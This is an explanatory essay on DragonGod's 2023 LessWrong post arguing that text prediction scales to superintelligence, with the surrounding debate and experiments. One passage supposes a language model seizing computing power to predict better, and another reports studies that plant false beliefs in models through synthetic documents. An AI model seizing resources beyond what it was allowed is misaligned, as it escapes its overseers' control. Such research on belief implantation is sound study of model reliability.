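# DragonGod's "The Limit of Language Models" and whether text prediction stops at human level

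## The question and the ideas the post builds on

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each piece of text that could come next in a passage. Developers train these programs on enormous collections of writing, nearly all of it by people, such as books, web pages, forum arguments and scientific papers. Does a program that learns only to guess the next word of human writing have a human ceiling, meaning a limit on its ability somewhere near the ability of the writers?

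*The Limit of Language Models* (DragonGod, 2023) claims that training for text prediction, pushed as far as it can go ("in the limit"), leads to general intelligence well beyond the human level, which DragonGod calls superintelligence. DragonGod posted the piece on LessWrong, a forum much concerned with AI and its risks, on 6 January 2023, and also on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. The thesis comes from "Simulators", a long essay of September 2022 by the pseudonymous writer Janus, and DragonGod thought too few people had absorbed it.

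The general idea is older still, though people have disagreed about where the limit lies. Goldberg (2023), in *Some remarks on Large Language Models*, recalls lecturing between about 2014 and 2017 on the idea that perfect language modelling is equivalent to being as intelligent as a human. nostalgebraist (2021), in *larger language models may disappoint you*, put the limit higher, arguing that a model that understood every pattern in its training text would have a large fraction of all human abilities taken together. It could write a textbook on étale cohomology (an advanced branch of geometry) and improvise both sides of a debate between leading economists. No single person can do all that, so such a model would surpass every individual writer, even though some human could do each thing it does. DragonGod goes further and expects abilities that the writers lack even collectively.

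### What the training measures

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the sentence "The kettle began to boil", a model in training has to predict "kettle" from "The", then "began" from "The kettle", and so on. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model to make the tokens that actually came next slightly more probable. To generate text, a separate step draws one token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

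A model with only this training is a base model. It is trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, as in an exam paper. Developers turn base models into chatbots by post-training, a later stage that rewards good answers instead of accurate predictions. In one common method, human raters score the model's replies, and reinforcement learning makes the highly rated kind more likely. In the discussion of the post, DragonGod restricted the term "language model" to systems optimised solely for predicting text. The thesis is therefore about base models, and a chatbot's skill is at best indirect evidence for it, since some of that skill may come from post-training.

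This first stage of training lowers the model's predictive loss, which is its average penalty per token over a long stretch of text. The penalty for each token is −log₂ of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a penalty of 1 bit, and a probability of 1/8 gives 3 bits. The penalty is zero when the probability is 1 and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. A loss of 3 bits means the model is, on average, about as unsure as someone choosing among eight equally likely tokens.

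Suppose a document records the tosses of a fair coin. A model that gives heads and tails a probability of 1/2 each has a loss of 1 bit on every toss. A model that instead gives heads 7/8 and tails 1/8 has a loss of about 0.19 bits on heads and 3 bits on tails, which averages to about 1.60 bits. No model can average less than 1 bit per toss, because the coin is random, so the other 0.60 bits come from the model's wrong probabilities.

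The same split holds for any text. Write p for the true probability of each possible next token, given the text so far, and q for the model's probability. Then, summing over the possible tokens,

Σ p log₂(1/q) = Σ p log₂(1/p) + Σ p log₂(p/q)

The left side is the expected loss. The first sum on the right is the text's entropy, or how unpredictable it is. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra loss from the model's imperfect predictions. It is never negative and reaches zero only when q equals p, so a model minimizes its expected loss by reporting the true probabilities.

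"In the limit" therefore means that the shortfall is gone, but the loss is still above zero. A perfect predictor would still have a loss of 1 bit on each toss of the coin. The remaining loss comes partly from real chance in the world and partly from facts that the earlier text doesn't reveal. A crime novelist knows who the murderer is while writing chapter one, but if chapter one gives nothing away, even an ideal predictor has to divide its probability among the suspects.

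A big enough model could memorise its training text and score almost perfectly on it while learning nothing of general use. In a passage that DragonGod quotes, Janus therefore describes the limit in terms of loss on a test set, meaning text that the developers kept out of training. The limit is an idealisation that assumes unlimited data and computing power, and Janus sets aside whether present methods could ever reach it.

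### Simulators and simulacra

Janus wrote "Simulators" shortly before ChatGPT came out, after spending a long time generating text with GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. AI safety writers had inherited categories for advanced AI: an agent pursues a goal, an oracle answers questions, and a genie carries out orders. A base model can produce text that looks like any of these wrote it, but it is not reliably any of them.

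Janus instead compares a language model to the laws of physics. Those laws determine how things change from one moment to the next, but are not themselves any of those things. A language model likewise supplies the rule by which a text develops from one token to the next. Janus calls the model a simulator, and calls the characters and processes that appear in its text simulacra. When a student fails an exam, the result is evidence about what the student knows, not about the laws of physics, even though those laws governed the movement of the pen. Another student, under the same physics, passes. A base model's wrong answer is likewise evidence about the character that the prompt called up, and another prompt may call up a better one. Users found this in practice. One got a poor answer to a question, then got a good one by asking how a super-smart AI would answer it.

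The distinction means that a simulator and its simulacra can differ in ability. A strong predictor can predict weak writers, and it gets better at predicting their mistakes as it improves. Janus writes that a simulacrum can have any level of competence up to the limit set by the model's power.

Janus's account of how capable the model itself can become gave DragonGod an "aha!" moment. Janus argues that the upper bound on what a dataset can teach is "the conditional structure of the universe" implied by all its trajectories together, rather than "the most capable trajectory" among them. A trajectory here is one recorded run of events, such as one author's text. Conditional structure means the regularities about what follows what, under which conditions. Astronomers' records illustrate this. Each lists planets' positions on certain nights, perhaps recorded by an observer who knew no theory,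 yet together the lists contain enough information to work out the laws of planetary motion. A learner that had to predict the next entry would gain by finding those laws, whereas matching the best observer would require only careful list-making.

Janus was arguing against the assumption, often attached to the phrase "behaviour cloning" (training a machine to copy a demonstrator), that the copy can never beat the original. The evidence Janus offered was weaker than the principle. Janus cited the Decision Transformer, a sequence-predicting model for games and control tasks, as a system that reached top performance after training on random behaviour. A researcher who had run such experiments replied in the comments that, on simulated robot tasks, the model trained on random data reached only about 4% of the performance it achieved with expert data. That does not refute the principle, since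 Janus had added that the knowledge might not be easy to extract, but it does show that a model can learn far less than its data contain.

The comments on the essay contain a long dispute about the word "simulator". Its defenders use it to describe the generation of text. The string of tokens is the state of a small world, and the model is the rule that takes it from one state to the next. This reading implies nothing about how the model arrives at its probabilities. The defenders say it is a mistake to read the word as meaning that the model runs a copy of the world inside itself. On that reading, the model represents the state of the Earth, or of an author's mind, steps that state forward in time and reads off the next word.

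Critics of the essay thought its language invited the second reading, which they had good reasons to find implausible. Simulating the Earth would take vastly more computation than any model has. Imitation also usually involves very little simulation of the thing being imitated. An actor who plays a medieval king thinks about the period, notices which scenes will be hard, solves problems with modern knowledge, and then presents the solution as something the king might have done.

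The defended reading is safe because it only describes how a model produces text. That description is equally true of good and bad models, so it cannot by itself show that prediction leads to superintelligence. That conclusion needs the separate claim about what a model would have to learn for its shortfall to vanish. DragonGod's version of that claim does not depend on an inner copy of the world either. DragonGod writes that language models can learn "the universe", and a footnote explains that this means learning an efficient map of it that is good enough for useful predictions.

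### The case for a human ceiling

The opposite view has a respectable argument behind it. In *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?*, a LessWrong post of 17 October 2022, Cleo Nardo (2022) describes a conversation with another guest at a housewarming party, who suggested that language models could not exceed human intelligence or knowledge because they learn from text that humans have written. ("GPT-N" stands for some future member of OpenAI's GPT series.) Nardo then filled in the reasoning. A model could predict all that text by modelling the people who wrote it. Modelling a whole person is more than anyone needs to do to guess that person's next word, but even that would not require superhuman ability.

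Nardo gives two examples of things a model doesn't need to be able to produce, because they aren't in the text it predicts: the genome of the next pandemic virus, which nobody knows, and proofs too hard for any mathematician.

The argument is stronger when stated in terms of loss. Training can only reward a model for narrowing the gap between its loss and the lowest possible loss. If a perfect model of the writers would close that gap, any further knowledge would not improve the score. This holds even in the limit of unlimited data and computing power.

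The answer then depends on whether the writers are the only source of the text. Nardo thinks they are not, because people also write down things they did not think up, such as the moves of chess programs. One commenter under Nardo's post preferred what they called Janus's "simulators thesis", and quoted the same passage that DragonGod would build on less than three months later. When told that the two arguments were the same, the commenter replied that the preference was only aesthetic. The arguments are very close, since both treat the world the writer was dealing with as a source of the text.

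One can also accept the simulator picture and still argue for a ceiling. According to *ASoT Thoughts on GPT-n*, another LessWrong post, the intelligence of each simulacrum is roughly capped at that of the smartest human in the training data. The post concludes that prompting such a model with "A solution to the alignment problem:" will never work. (The alignment problem is how to get AI systems to do what people intend.) The model would write what some person might have written under that heading, and no person has the solution. Pointing to chess programs in the training data does not answer this argument, because a model might have learned much that no human knows and still give a human-sounding reply to a human-sounding prompt.

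People who disagree about "the" human ceiling may be disagreeing about different things. Nardo's party guest was talking about what training rewards, that is, whether a superhuman skill would lower the loss. What the model knows is a separate matter, because a model may not acquire a skill that training rewards. Nardo claims only that human authorship does not rule out superhuman chess; the design of the network might. Nardo also offers two tests of whether a model has learned chess, which would work for other skills too. A model has learned a skill if its internal numbers contain machinery for it, or if a programmer could build a short program that has the skill by repeatedly giving the model the right prompts. The argument about simulacra concerns a third matter, which is what the model writes when someone asks.

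If the training text includes decades of hourly readings from thousands of weather stations, a model that forecasts better than any meteorologist will give higher probabilities to the readings that actually came next, so training rewards superhuman forecasting. A particular model may still fail to learn this, because the network is too small or the calculation is too long for the fixed amount of computation it does for each token. Even if a model does learn it, when someone types "Will it rain in Leeds on Saturday?" in the style of a local forum post, the probable next words are whatever a forum user would reply, which is likely to be a guess or a joke.

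## DragonGod's argument, premise by premise

DragonGod spreads the argument of *The Limit of Language Models* over several short passages. Put in order, it has four steps:

1. Modelling is transitive, meaning that a model of a model of something is also a model of the thing itself. Language is a model of reality, and GPT-3 is a model of language, so GPT-3 is a model of reality.
2. The world produces text, as well as people, so perfect prediction requires learning the processes in the world behind the text.
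3. Humanity's recorded knowledge is therefore a lower bound on what a language model can learn in the limit, and it contains conclusions that nobody has yet drawn.
4. So text prediction can scale to superintelligence.

DragonGod had accepted the first step by July 2020, well before reading Janus. The other three came from working out where it led.

### From text to the world

DragonGod illustrates the first step with the sentence "Dogs are mammals", which appears in text more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals. A program that learns this regularity has learned something about animals. DragonGod grants that language is a flawed map of the world. For instance, English writers use "black sheep" more than "white sheep", though most sheep are white.

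The weak point is transitivity, because not every relation passes along a chain. If Ann is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carl, then Ann is taller than Carl. But if Ann knows Ben and Ben knows Carl, Ann may never have met Carl. DragonGod neither defines "models" nor argues that it is transitive like "taller than". One rough way to quantify this relation is to read "X models Y" as "X correlates with Y", where a correlation of 1 means two quantities move together perfectly, 0 means no linear relation and −1 means they move in exactly opposite directions.

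On that reading the premise is false. If X and Y have correlation a, and Y and Z have correlation b, then the correlation r between X and Z can lie anywhere in this range:

ab − √((1 − a²)(1 − b²)) ≤ r ≤ ab + √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))

The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves this and shows that r can reach both ends of the range. With a and b both at 0.6, the product is 0.36 and the square-root term is 0.64, so r can be anything from −0.28 to 1. Two fairly strong positive correlations are therefore compatible with a negative correlation between the outer two variables. The statistics magazine Significance reports a real example. Among New York Yankees batters in the 2000 season, triples correlated with base hits at 0.526 and base hits with home runs at 0.293, but triples correlated with home runs at −0.096.

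When the two correlations are equal, each must exceed about 0.71 to guarantee that the first and last variables correlate positively. If both are 0.9, the correlation between the first and last could be as low as 0.62, and if both are 0.99, it could be as low as 0.96. The guaranteed correlation approaches 1 only as both correlations do, which is why DragonGod's argument needs "in the limit". The first step guarantees very little about GPT-3 as it was in 2020.

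The worst case is probably too pessimistic here, though. For variables picked at random among those with the two given correlations, the expected r is their product, 0.36. A commenter on the correlation post adds that correlation often carries through when the middle variable transmits an influence from one end to the other. Text plays that role because a language model has no contact with the world except through text, though the correlation still weakens at each link.

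Lowering the loss, even to the limit, brings the model closer to the text but does not bring the text closer to the world. When b is 1, the range in the formula shrinks to the single value a, so a perfect model of text that tracks the world at 0.6 also tracks the world at 0.6. How well the model tracks the world then depends on how much the text as a whole contains about it. That can be much more than any single document contains, just as a hundred bad thermometers with unrelated errors can together give a good reading.

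### Text that the world produces

To argue that the text contains a great deal, DragonGod lists timestamps and other measurements, log files, databases, experiment records, research findings and articles in quantitative journals. In all of these, something other than a writer's opinions largely determines what comes next. For example, a server's log might record when each night's backup finished. To predict the next entry well, a model has to learn the backup schedule and how the running time grows with the amount of data, and even a perfect understanding of the engineer who set up the log would be little help.

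People are also among the processes that produce text, and DragonGod expects a sufficiently capable model to predict their behaviour to any desired accuracy. A footnote limits this claim to differences that show up in text.

One commenter on LessWrong objected that the training text is "a babel of unreliable and contradictory opinions", so a model that learns to imitate all of it might end up modelling internet nonsense. DragonGod replied that this did not match experience with GPT-3 and ChatGPT, whose knowledge seemed coherent. DragonGod argued that much online text reports facts, and that training a model to predict this text favours learning the structure of reality. Factual and fictional writing also usually differ in style and presentation, and DragonGod had not seen large models confuse the two.

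Experiments have since tested these impressions. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small language models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Krestnikov measured the correct answer's share of the probability against every wrong answer the error-making procedure could have produced. A model that reproduced the frequencies in its training text would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) gave the correct answers 59%. When the errors all came from one consistent false rule, the share was 49%, and Krestnikov attributes the shortfall to the length of the answers. In a related set-up, models of up to 3 billion parameters scored about 55–57% with random errors and about 50% with a consistent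 rule. The models partly filtered out random errors but, for all but one of the rules tried, did not filter out consistent ones.

In the limit, even the preference for right answers over random errors would vanish. If half the solutions in a body of text are wrong, a model gets the lowest loss by giving the right answer a probability of one half. But to do this on new problems, it has to be able to compute the right answer. In the consistent case it must also have learned the false rule, and the loss doesn't identify which of the two systems is true. So the commenter is right that prediction does not reward a model for writing the truth, and DragonGod can still be right that a perfect predictor must have learned it.

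Genre might help with that, as DragonGod suggested. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (2023), researchers attached one tag to definitions from a reliable source and another to definitions from an unreliable one. The model learned the difference from ordinary next-token training alone, and then absorbed new definitions much more readily when they carried the reliable tag. Current models are also good at recognising well-known fiction. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) asked an 8-billion-parameter model whether various things were real or fictional. It separated real things from famous fictional ones such as Hogwarts well, and kept most of that ability after further training on documents about thousands of false facts. That model had gone through post-training, so the result is only indirect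 evidence about pure text prediction.

Hogwarts is an easy case, but a falsehood written in the style of fact is much harder to catch. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) generated documents such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers that treated a false claim as true. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter chat model on 40,000 of these documents, mixed with an equal amount of ordinary web text. When the claim was plausible, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane, the model often used it in practical tasks and defended it in argument. Telling the model that its recent training had included something false, and that it should answer from common sense and first principles, only slightly weakened its adherence to the claim. The model's belief in claims that contradict basic science, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, held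 up much less well under scrutiny.

Models' preferences among sources are also easy to reverse. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models prompts containing conflicting information. The models preferred government and newspaper sources to individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse the preference. DragonGod's reply is right that models use cues about genre and source, but those cues don't always indicate what is true. Even a perfect predictor would miss a falsehood that fits everything else in the text.

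### Conclusions nobody has drawn

The third step is that a model that had learned all the knowledge people have written down would already know more than any individual. DragonGod adds that a powerful enough model could combine this knowledge and draw important conclusions implicit in it that nobody has noticed.

The post's evidence is one footnote about a ring theorist (a mathematician who studies a kind of algebraic structure) who coaxed ChatGPT into developing new, logically sound concepts and giving examples of them. DragonGod extrapolates from this example to many significant theoretical insights. The example is weak evidence for that because ChatGPT had been through post-training, an expert was steering it, and inventing a sound definition falls well short of making a discovery.

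A better case for the step comes from astronomy. In the early 1840s, the recorded positions of Uranus were drifting away from the calculated ones because an unidentified planet was pulling on it. A model predicting the next entries in the tables would have lowered its loss by inferring that Neptune was there. This works because the undiscovered fact affected the text. Now suppose that two medical papers together imply a cure, but no one ever combines their findings. The cure may affect nothing that anyone writes later, in which case training does not reward a model for finding it. The model might still find it through a general skill at combining results, which it could have learned from published work where researchers did combine them. Researchers can test whether training on text produces that skill by using vintage language models, which learn only from text written before a chosen date.

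Another commenter accepted that prediction can lead to knowledge humans lack, but thought text was the wrong thing to predict because it is too high-level and carries human biases. This commenter suggested predicting raw binary data instead. In the extreme case, the data would come from a camera and microphone pointed at the world, and a model could predict it well only by learning physics.

### What perfect prediction requires and what training produces

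DragonGod contrasts text prediction with Go. Developers will not get general intelligence by optimising a system to play Go, however hard they try, and DragonGod thinks the same is true of most cognitive tasks. The post doesn't explain why text is different, but the reason is that a fact about almost anything helps to predict some piece of text, while nothing outside the board helps a Go player.

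This supports a claim about what perfect prediction would take. DragonGod concludes that arbitrarily high accuracy at predicting text "necessarily requires strongly superhuman general intelligence". But the thesis at the top of the post is that models optimised for low predictive loss converge towards such intelligence. The first claim doesn't establish the second, because training for a task doesn't always produce the abilities that perfect performance would require. For example, training for the high jump doesn't produce the superhuman legs needed to clear five metres.

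DragonGod narrows the gap in the footnotes by weakening the thesis. A note to the sentence "Text prediction can scale to superintelligence" adds "at least in principle" and leaves aside whether current architectures (network designs) will scale that far. One commenter also separated principle from practice, granting that in the limit a language model is a superhumanly good predictor and comparing it to Solomonoff induction. This is an ideal method of prediction that considers every computer program that could have produced the data and gives more weight to shorter ones. No real computer can carry it out, and the commenter was unsure whether neural networks could get anywhere near it.

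One reason to expect models to have trouble approaching the limit is that difficult reasoning can reduce average loss very little. Suppose a difficult piece of reasoning reduces a model's loss by 10 bits on one token in a million. Its average loss falls by 0.00001 bits per token. Predicting commas slightly better could easily reduce it more. In the limit the model has to make every such improvement, but in a real training run the hard and rare ones compete for the model's capacity with a vast number of easier ones.

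In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) report swings in model behaviour that may reflect this competition. They tested copies of the OLMo3 models that the developers had saved at intervals during training. In one test, the model saw three sums whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that does the arithmetic answers 8, and one that continues the pattern answers 4. On tests of this kind, the 32-billion-parameter model was right 81% of the time after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. The models also swung between tracking what is true and tracking what merely sounds true. The loss looked stable during these swings. Larger models did better, but showed the same swings on harder tasks. These results don't affect the claim about the limit, but they do mean that a low loss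 partway there is poor evidence that a model has learned the deeper structure.

### The caveats in the post

DragonGod lists several limits of the text itself. Much human knowledge is tacit, like a potter's sense of when the clay is right, and DragonGod thinks most of it has probably never been written down. Some recorded knowledge is hard to access or in a form that a language model can't easily use. DragonGod suspects that people pass on most useful, purely mental work in language, but accepts that a model may not be able to learn every ability of human civilisation from text. A particular model will also fall short of the limit if its training text is too narrow or its architecture can't support a given skill.

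A deeper caveat is that the text may be consistent with more than one universe. For example, before a Soviet probe took the first photographs of the Moon's far side in 1959, nothing in writing settled whether most of it has dark plains like those that cover much of the near side. An ideal predictor trained on text written before then would have had to divide its probability between the possibilities, however much computing power it had. DragonGod accepts that a model may be unable, even in principle, to learn features of the universe that have left no trace in the record. This considerably weakens the post's boldest claim, that language models can learn "the universe".

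A commenter replied that the loss may not matter much, since classical mechanics is extremely useful even though it isn't the true nature of the universe either. A model that had learned only the minimum structure needed to account for human writing could also be very useful, and dangerous. This seems right, and it fits DragonGod's own explanation of "the universe" as an efficient map, but the quoted line suggests something more ambitious than a useful map of what people have observed.

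### The dispute over architecture

The longest technical exchange in the comments was about the network's design. One commenter bet that no training could make GPT-3 simulate a conscious mind, because the network computes relatively few steps for each token, which seemed too few for anything so elaborate. The commenter allowed that, with the right parameters and prompt, the model might spread the work over many tokens by writing out a long internal monologue.

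The same commenter then asked whether such a network is Turing-complete, meaning able to carry out any computation a computer could, given enough time and memory. It isn't, because the network and the text it can take in at once are both finite, so it can only be in a finite number of states. The commenter proposed adding an external memory. Whenever the model wrote a command to store or fetch a number at some address, the user would carry it out and report back.

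Someone replied that this would be enough in principle. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, is itself a finite device with unlimited space for notes, and a language model can serve as the finite device. But the same person called the result "not at all helpful", since ordinary training on text would not teach a model to use its notes that way. The first commenter agreed and said that this had been the point of the question. The distinction between "requires" and "produces" applies here too, because suitable parameters may exist without training ever finding them.

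DragonGod answered that such limits are specific to particular models and do not apply to every system that developers might select for predicting text well. The post was about the limits of language models in general. The commenter worried that such a broad definition might include everything able to use language, even humans, so DragonGod restricted the term to pure text predictors. DragonGod also agreed to mention architecture, and the post now has a sentence on it.

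The defence works, because GPT-3's shortcomings can't refute a thesis that covers any possible text predictor. But such a thesis also can't be used to predict what GPT-3's successors will do.

### Power-seeking and mindcrime

DragonGod concludes that text prediction is not an inherently safe thing to optimise for, meaning, according to a footnote, that a model could be dangerous in some circumstances, not that it is dangerous by nature. One commenter asked whether a model might seize computing power to predict better. When told that language models are too short-sighted to act for the sake of easier predictions later, the commenter replied that recommender systems also have a short-sighted goal, predicting the next click, and can still gain by making their users more predictable. The answer was that a language model's predictions during training do not affect the text it sees next, so training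 never selects for taking control of anything.

"Mindcrime" is harm to conscious minds that a computer simulates. DragonGod raises it because the most efficient way to predict a conscious person's writing might be to create a conscious simulation of that person. DragonGod came to consider mindcrime much less likely because text may not capture inner experience, but adds in a footnote that this reassurance may not last, since future models will probably learn from more than text.

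## Whether predicting text is harder than writing it

DragonGod's case for superhuman prediction rests on how much of the world shows up in text. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of AI, reaches the same conclusion by comparing the predictor with the writer. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023), he argues that predicting what someone will write next can take more intelligence than writing it. He asks readers to imagine sitting in a box and predicting every next word on the internet, and to consider whether the difficulty of that task stops at the intelligence of the smartest person who wrote any of it.

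In the LessWrong comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, DragonGod quoted Janus's passage about the conditional structure of the universe and described *The Limit of Language Models* as a poor attempt to draw attention to the same thesis.

### Multiplying and factoring

Yudkowsky imagines a list somewhere on the internet in which each line gives the product of two prime numbers, followed by the primes themselves, such as "8051, 83, 97". The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, but the predictor sees 8051 first and has to factor it to predict the rest of the line.

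A predictor that uses only the fact that both factors are two-digit primes can do no better than give each of the 21 such primes a probability of 1/21. Its loss is log₂ 21, or about 4.4 bits, on each factor, for a total of about 8.8 bits. A predictor that can divide but not factor has the same 4.4-bit loss on 83 but no loss on 97, because it can compute 8051 ÷ 83. A predictor that can factor can compute both numbers from the start. If the writer puts them in random order, its loss is 1 bit on the first number, because either could come first, and zero on the second. Training therefore rewards a model for learning to factor, even though the writer didn't need to factor anything.

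With longer primes, multiplication stays easy, but factoring the product becomes so hard that common forms of encryption rely on that difficulty. Yudkowsky says GPT models obviously won't be able to do it for large primes. His second example uses a hash function, which turns text into a string of characters and is easy to compute but extremely hard to reverse. Anyone can write a sentence, compute its hash and post the hash followed by the sentence. A model would have to break the function to predict an unusual sentence from its hash.

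Both examples depend on the order of the text. If the line read "83, 97, 8051", the predictor would only need to multiply. Tom Shlomi, commenting on the EA Forum copy of the post, pointed out that texts often describe outcomes before the events that led to them. An accident report may open with the crash and describe the cracked bolt that caused it ten pages later. A model that could predict the bolt would have done much of the investigators' work.

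### Writers who only record what happened

Some writers don't understand what they are writing about, and don't need to. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a July 2026 issue of the newsletter AGI Friday, gives an example that it credits to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Doctors are writing case histories of patients with a new disease. One doctor records that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever, but doesn't know why this happened. According to the newsletter, a weak model would predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough", but a model that kept improving would end up with a theory of the disease.

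Suppose half the patients with the cough develop a fever. A model that has learned only this rate has a loss of 1 bit per patient when predicting who will develop one. If the patients who develop a fever are exactly those who have handled bats, a model that has learned this connection has a loss of zero. The doctors' records contain the connection even if no doctor has noticed it.

An epidemiologist with the same records could also have found it. The example shows that a predictor can need more understanding than the writers had, but not that it can need more than any human could have. Cleo Nardo gives a chess example that does require superhuman skill. If the training text includes many games between copies of Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human player, a model has to play at Stockfish's level to get the lowest loss on those games. A good club player could predict the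 obvious recaptures but would get a high loss on the moves that only make sense twenty moves later.

Yudkowsky's examples of this kind are the results sections of scientific papers and news stories about what happened on a particular day. In both cases the writer has already seen the outcome, and the predictor has not.

### Predicting people

Yudkowsky also argues that predicting a person is harder than being one. Predicting which wrong answer a pupil will give to a sum takes knowledge of both arithmetic and the pupil, while the pupil needs no skill to get it wrong. Yudkowsky compares such a predictor to an actress who can guess and perform a person's mistakes without being equally prone to them. People also spend hours or days on a passage, whereas a model has a fixed number of steps for each token. In the most extreme example, someone makes up a string of nonsense words ending in "mongo",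 and a very powerful mind that has read the person's entire social media history gives "mongo" a probability of 20%.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, thought these were bad examples. The easiest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the same faulty process that produced it, which doesn't require a superior mind. Predicting random errors would be like predicting lottery numbers. Kulveit thought a mind that could foresee "mongo" would be so far beyond superintelligence that it belonged in thought experiments. A model with limited resources would do better to use them elsewhere.

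Kulveit is right about the nonsense words. Much of the loss in predicting them is probably entropy, like the 1 bit for each toss of a fair coin, which no amount of intelligence can remove. The chess and factoring examples don't have this problem, because the earlier text and the rules determine much of what follows.

### Whether the task is harder than being human

Yudkowsky's post ends with the stronger claim that GPT models train on a task harder than being an actual human. He calls this "naked mathematical truth". Kulveit objected that brains also learn partly by predicting their next sensory input, and that this task has no upper limit either. Kulveit gave the example of a friend who had worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson. Those data also reached the friend's brain through the senses, and predicting them meant modelling huge numbers of particle collisions.

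Kulveit called the comparison a type error, meaning a comparison between things of different kinds. The difficulty of "predict text" or "be a human" depends on how well the task has to be done. Even when that is specified, it may be unclear which task is harder. GPT-4 predicted text better than humans can, but it could not do what humans do at a human level. A phone can store a random 50,000-digit number that a person couldn't remember, but that doesn't make the phone more intelligent.

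The blogger Scott Alexander (2026) develops the comparison with brains in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. Under a theory called predictive coding, the brain constantly predicts its next sensory input and adjusts its connections when the prediction is wrong. A child learns addition partly because only addition correctly predicts what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Yet an adult doing sums is not thinking about what a teacher will say. Alexander argues that next-token prediction similarly describes how a model learned but explains little about how it works inside.

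One of Alexander's examples is the line break, which is a token. Researchers at Anthropic, an AI company, studied how its model Claude predicts where a line of text will end. They found that the model represents its position in the line as a point on a curve in a six-dimensional space. It compares this position with the expected line length by, in effect, rotating one curve against another. Keeping count is a modest example of a skill that a model has to learn for prediction but that the writer didn't need, since the writer's software may have inserted the line breaks automatically.

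The analogy with brains also bears on whether training can produce what perfect prediction requires. If predictive coding is right, brains have already become generally intelligent largely by predicting, despite limited resources. But brains are only one case, and as Alexander says, evolution had shaped them before they started learning.

### What survives of the argument

Yudkowsky replied to Kulveit that he wrote the post to correct a particular mistake, the belief that a system trained to imitate human text has no reason to learn anything humans can't do. Being human is not enough to solve the prediction task. He agreed that predicting text perfectly is not harder in principle than doing perfectly everything humans evolved to do. A defender on LessWrong similarly read the argument as being about which way training pushes a model that has already reached human ability. Such a model could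 still improve many of its predictions by becoming more capable, so training keeps pushing it to do so.

Kulveit accepted that conclusion but still objected to the reasoning. In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, a LessWrong user preferred Nardo's earlier post, which had established the same point without the unsupported comparison. That preference seems fair. The reviewer added that the question was losing practical importance by 2024, because developers were also using machine-generated data and post-training.

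The surviving claim doesn't establish how far training will take any real model. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, illustrated this with a version of rock paper scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Playing perfectly requires breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's Last Theorem. A player who picks at random still wins a third of the time, so that win rate is no evidence that a program can break codes, however hard perfect play would be.

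A LessWrong commenter pointed out that a model may also predict very hard sequences by memorising them. A web page that explains encryption with a worked example may have many copies, and a model trained on them could fill in the prime factors without being able to factor numbers.

Another objection concerned text in which humans make all the decisions. An EA Forum commenter imagined training a future GPT model only on human chess games. The commenter expected it to model a world champion's psychology, learn to play human chess, and lose badly to Stockfish. Shlomi replied that the order of the text matters here too. If each record names the winner before listing the moves, a good enough predictor could play superhuman chess when prompted with "This is a game which white wins". This would require the model to have learned enough about what makes moves win to play better than the humans in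 its training data, and the commenter doubted that it could learn this by matching patterns in their games.

Christiano expected language models to become much smarter than humans in the limit, but he also expected AI to transform the world long before then. Until the limit, where a model's most useful thinking comes from is an empirical question. A model might predict the outcome of a news story directly, or it might predict the words of a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second method works better, some of the model's ability comes from copying human reasoning. Christiano thought each method was better in some ways. Models have learned a lot about how news stories unfold that people never put into words, but copying human steps seemed to him the most useful approach for most valuable work.

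### People and models at the same task

People are bad at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with text from a large collection of web pages. In the first, 60 people went through passages guessing each token before seeing it. They made 18,530 guesses and were right 29% of the time on average. GPT-3 was right 56% of the time on the same collection. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million parameters, did better than every participant.

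Practice didn't help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and their scores stayed between 26% and 32%. The gap between people and models narrowed considerably on tokens that were whole words, so some of it may reflect people's unfamiliarity with how the models' text is split into tokens.

The loss depends on probabilities, not just top guesses. People can't write down a probability for each of about 50,000 possible tokens, so the second experiment measured their loss indirectly. Shlegeris and colleagues showed 54 people the start of a passage and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by a small version of GPT-2. The participants chose among 11 levels of confidence, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. The researchers estimated from 1,640 such comparisons that people had a higher loss than even the small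 GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters.

This second result is less precise. When tested on language models, the method underestimated their loss by up to half a bit per token, though the gap between people and models was much larger. Some players found the scoring confusing, and people are bad at giving accurate probabilities, so the experiment may understate how well people predict language.

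Both experiments support the idea that predicting and writing are different skills. The people who lost to GPT-2 at prediction could write far more coherent text than it could. A writer needs only one reasonable continuation, but a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and benefits from knowing how common each name and phrase is.

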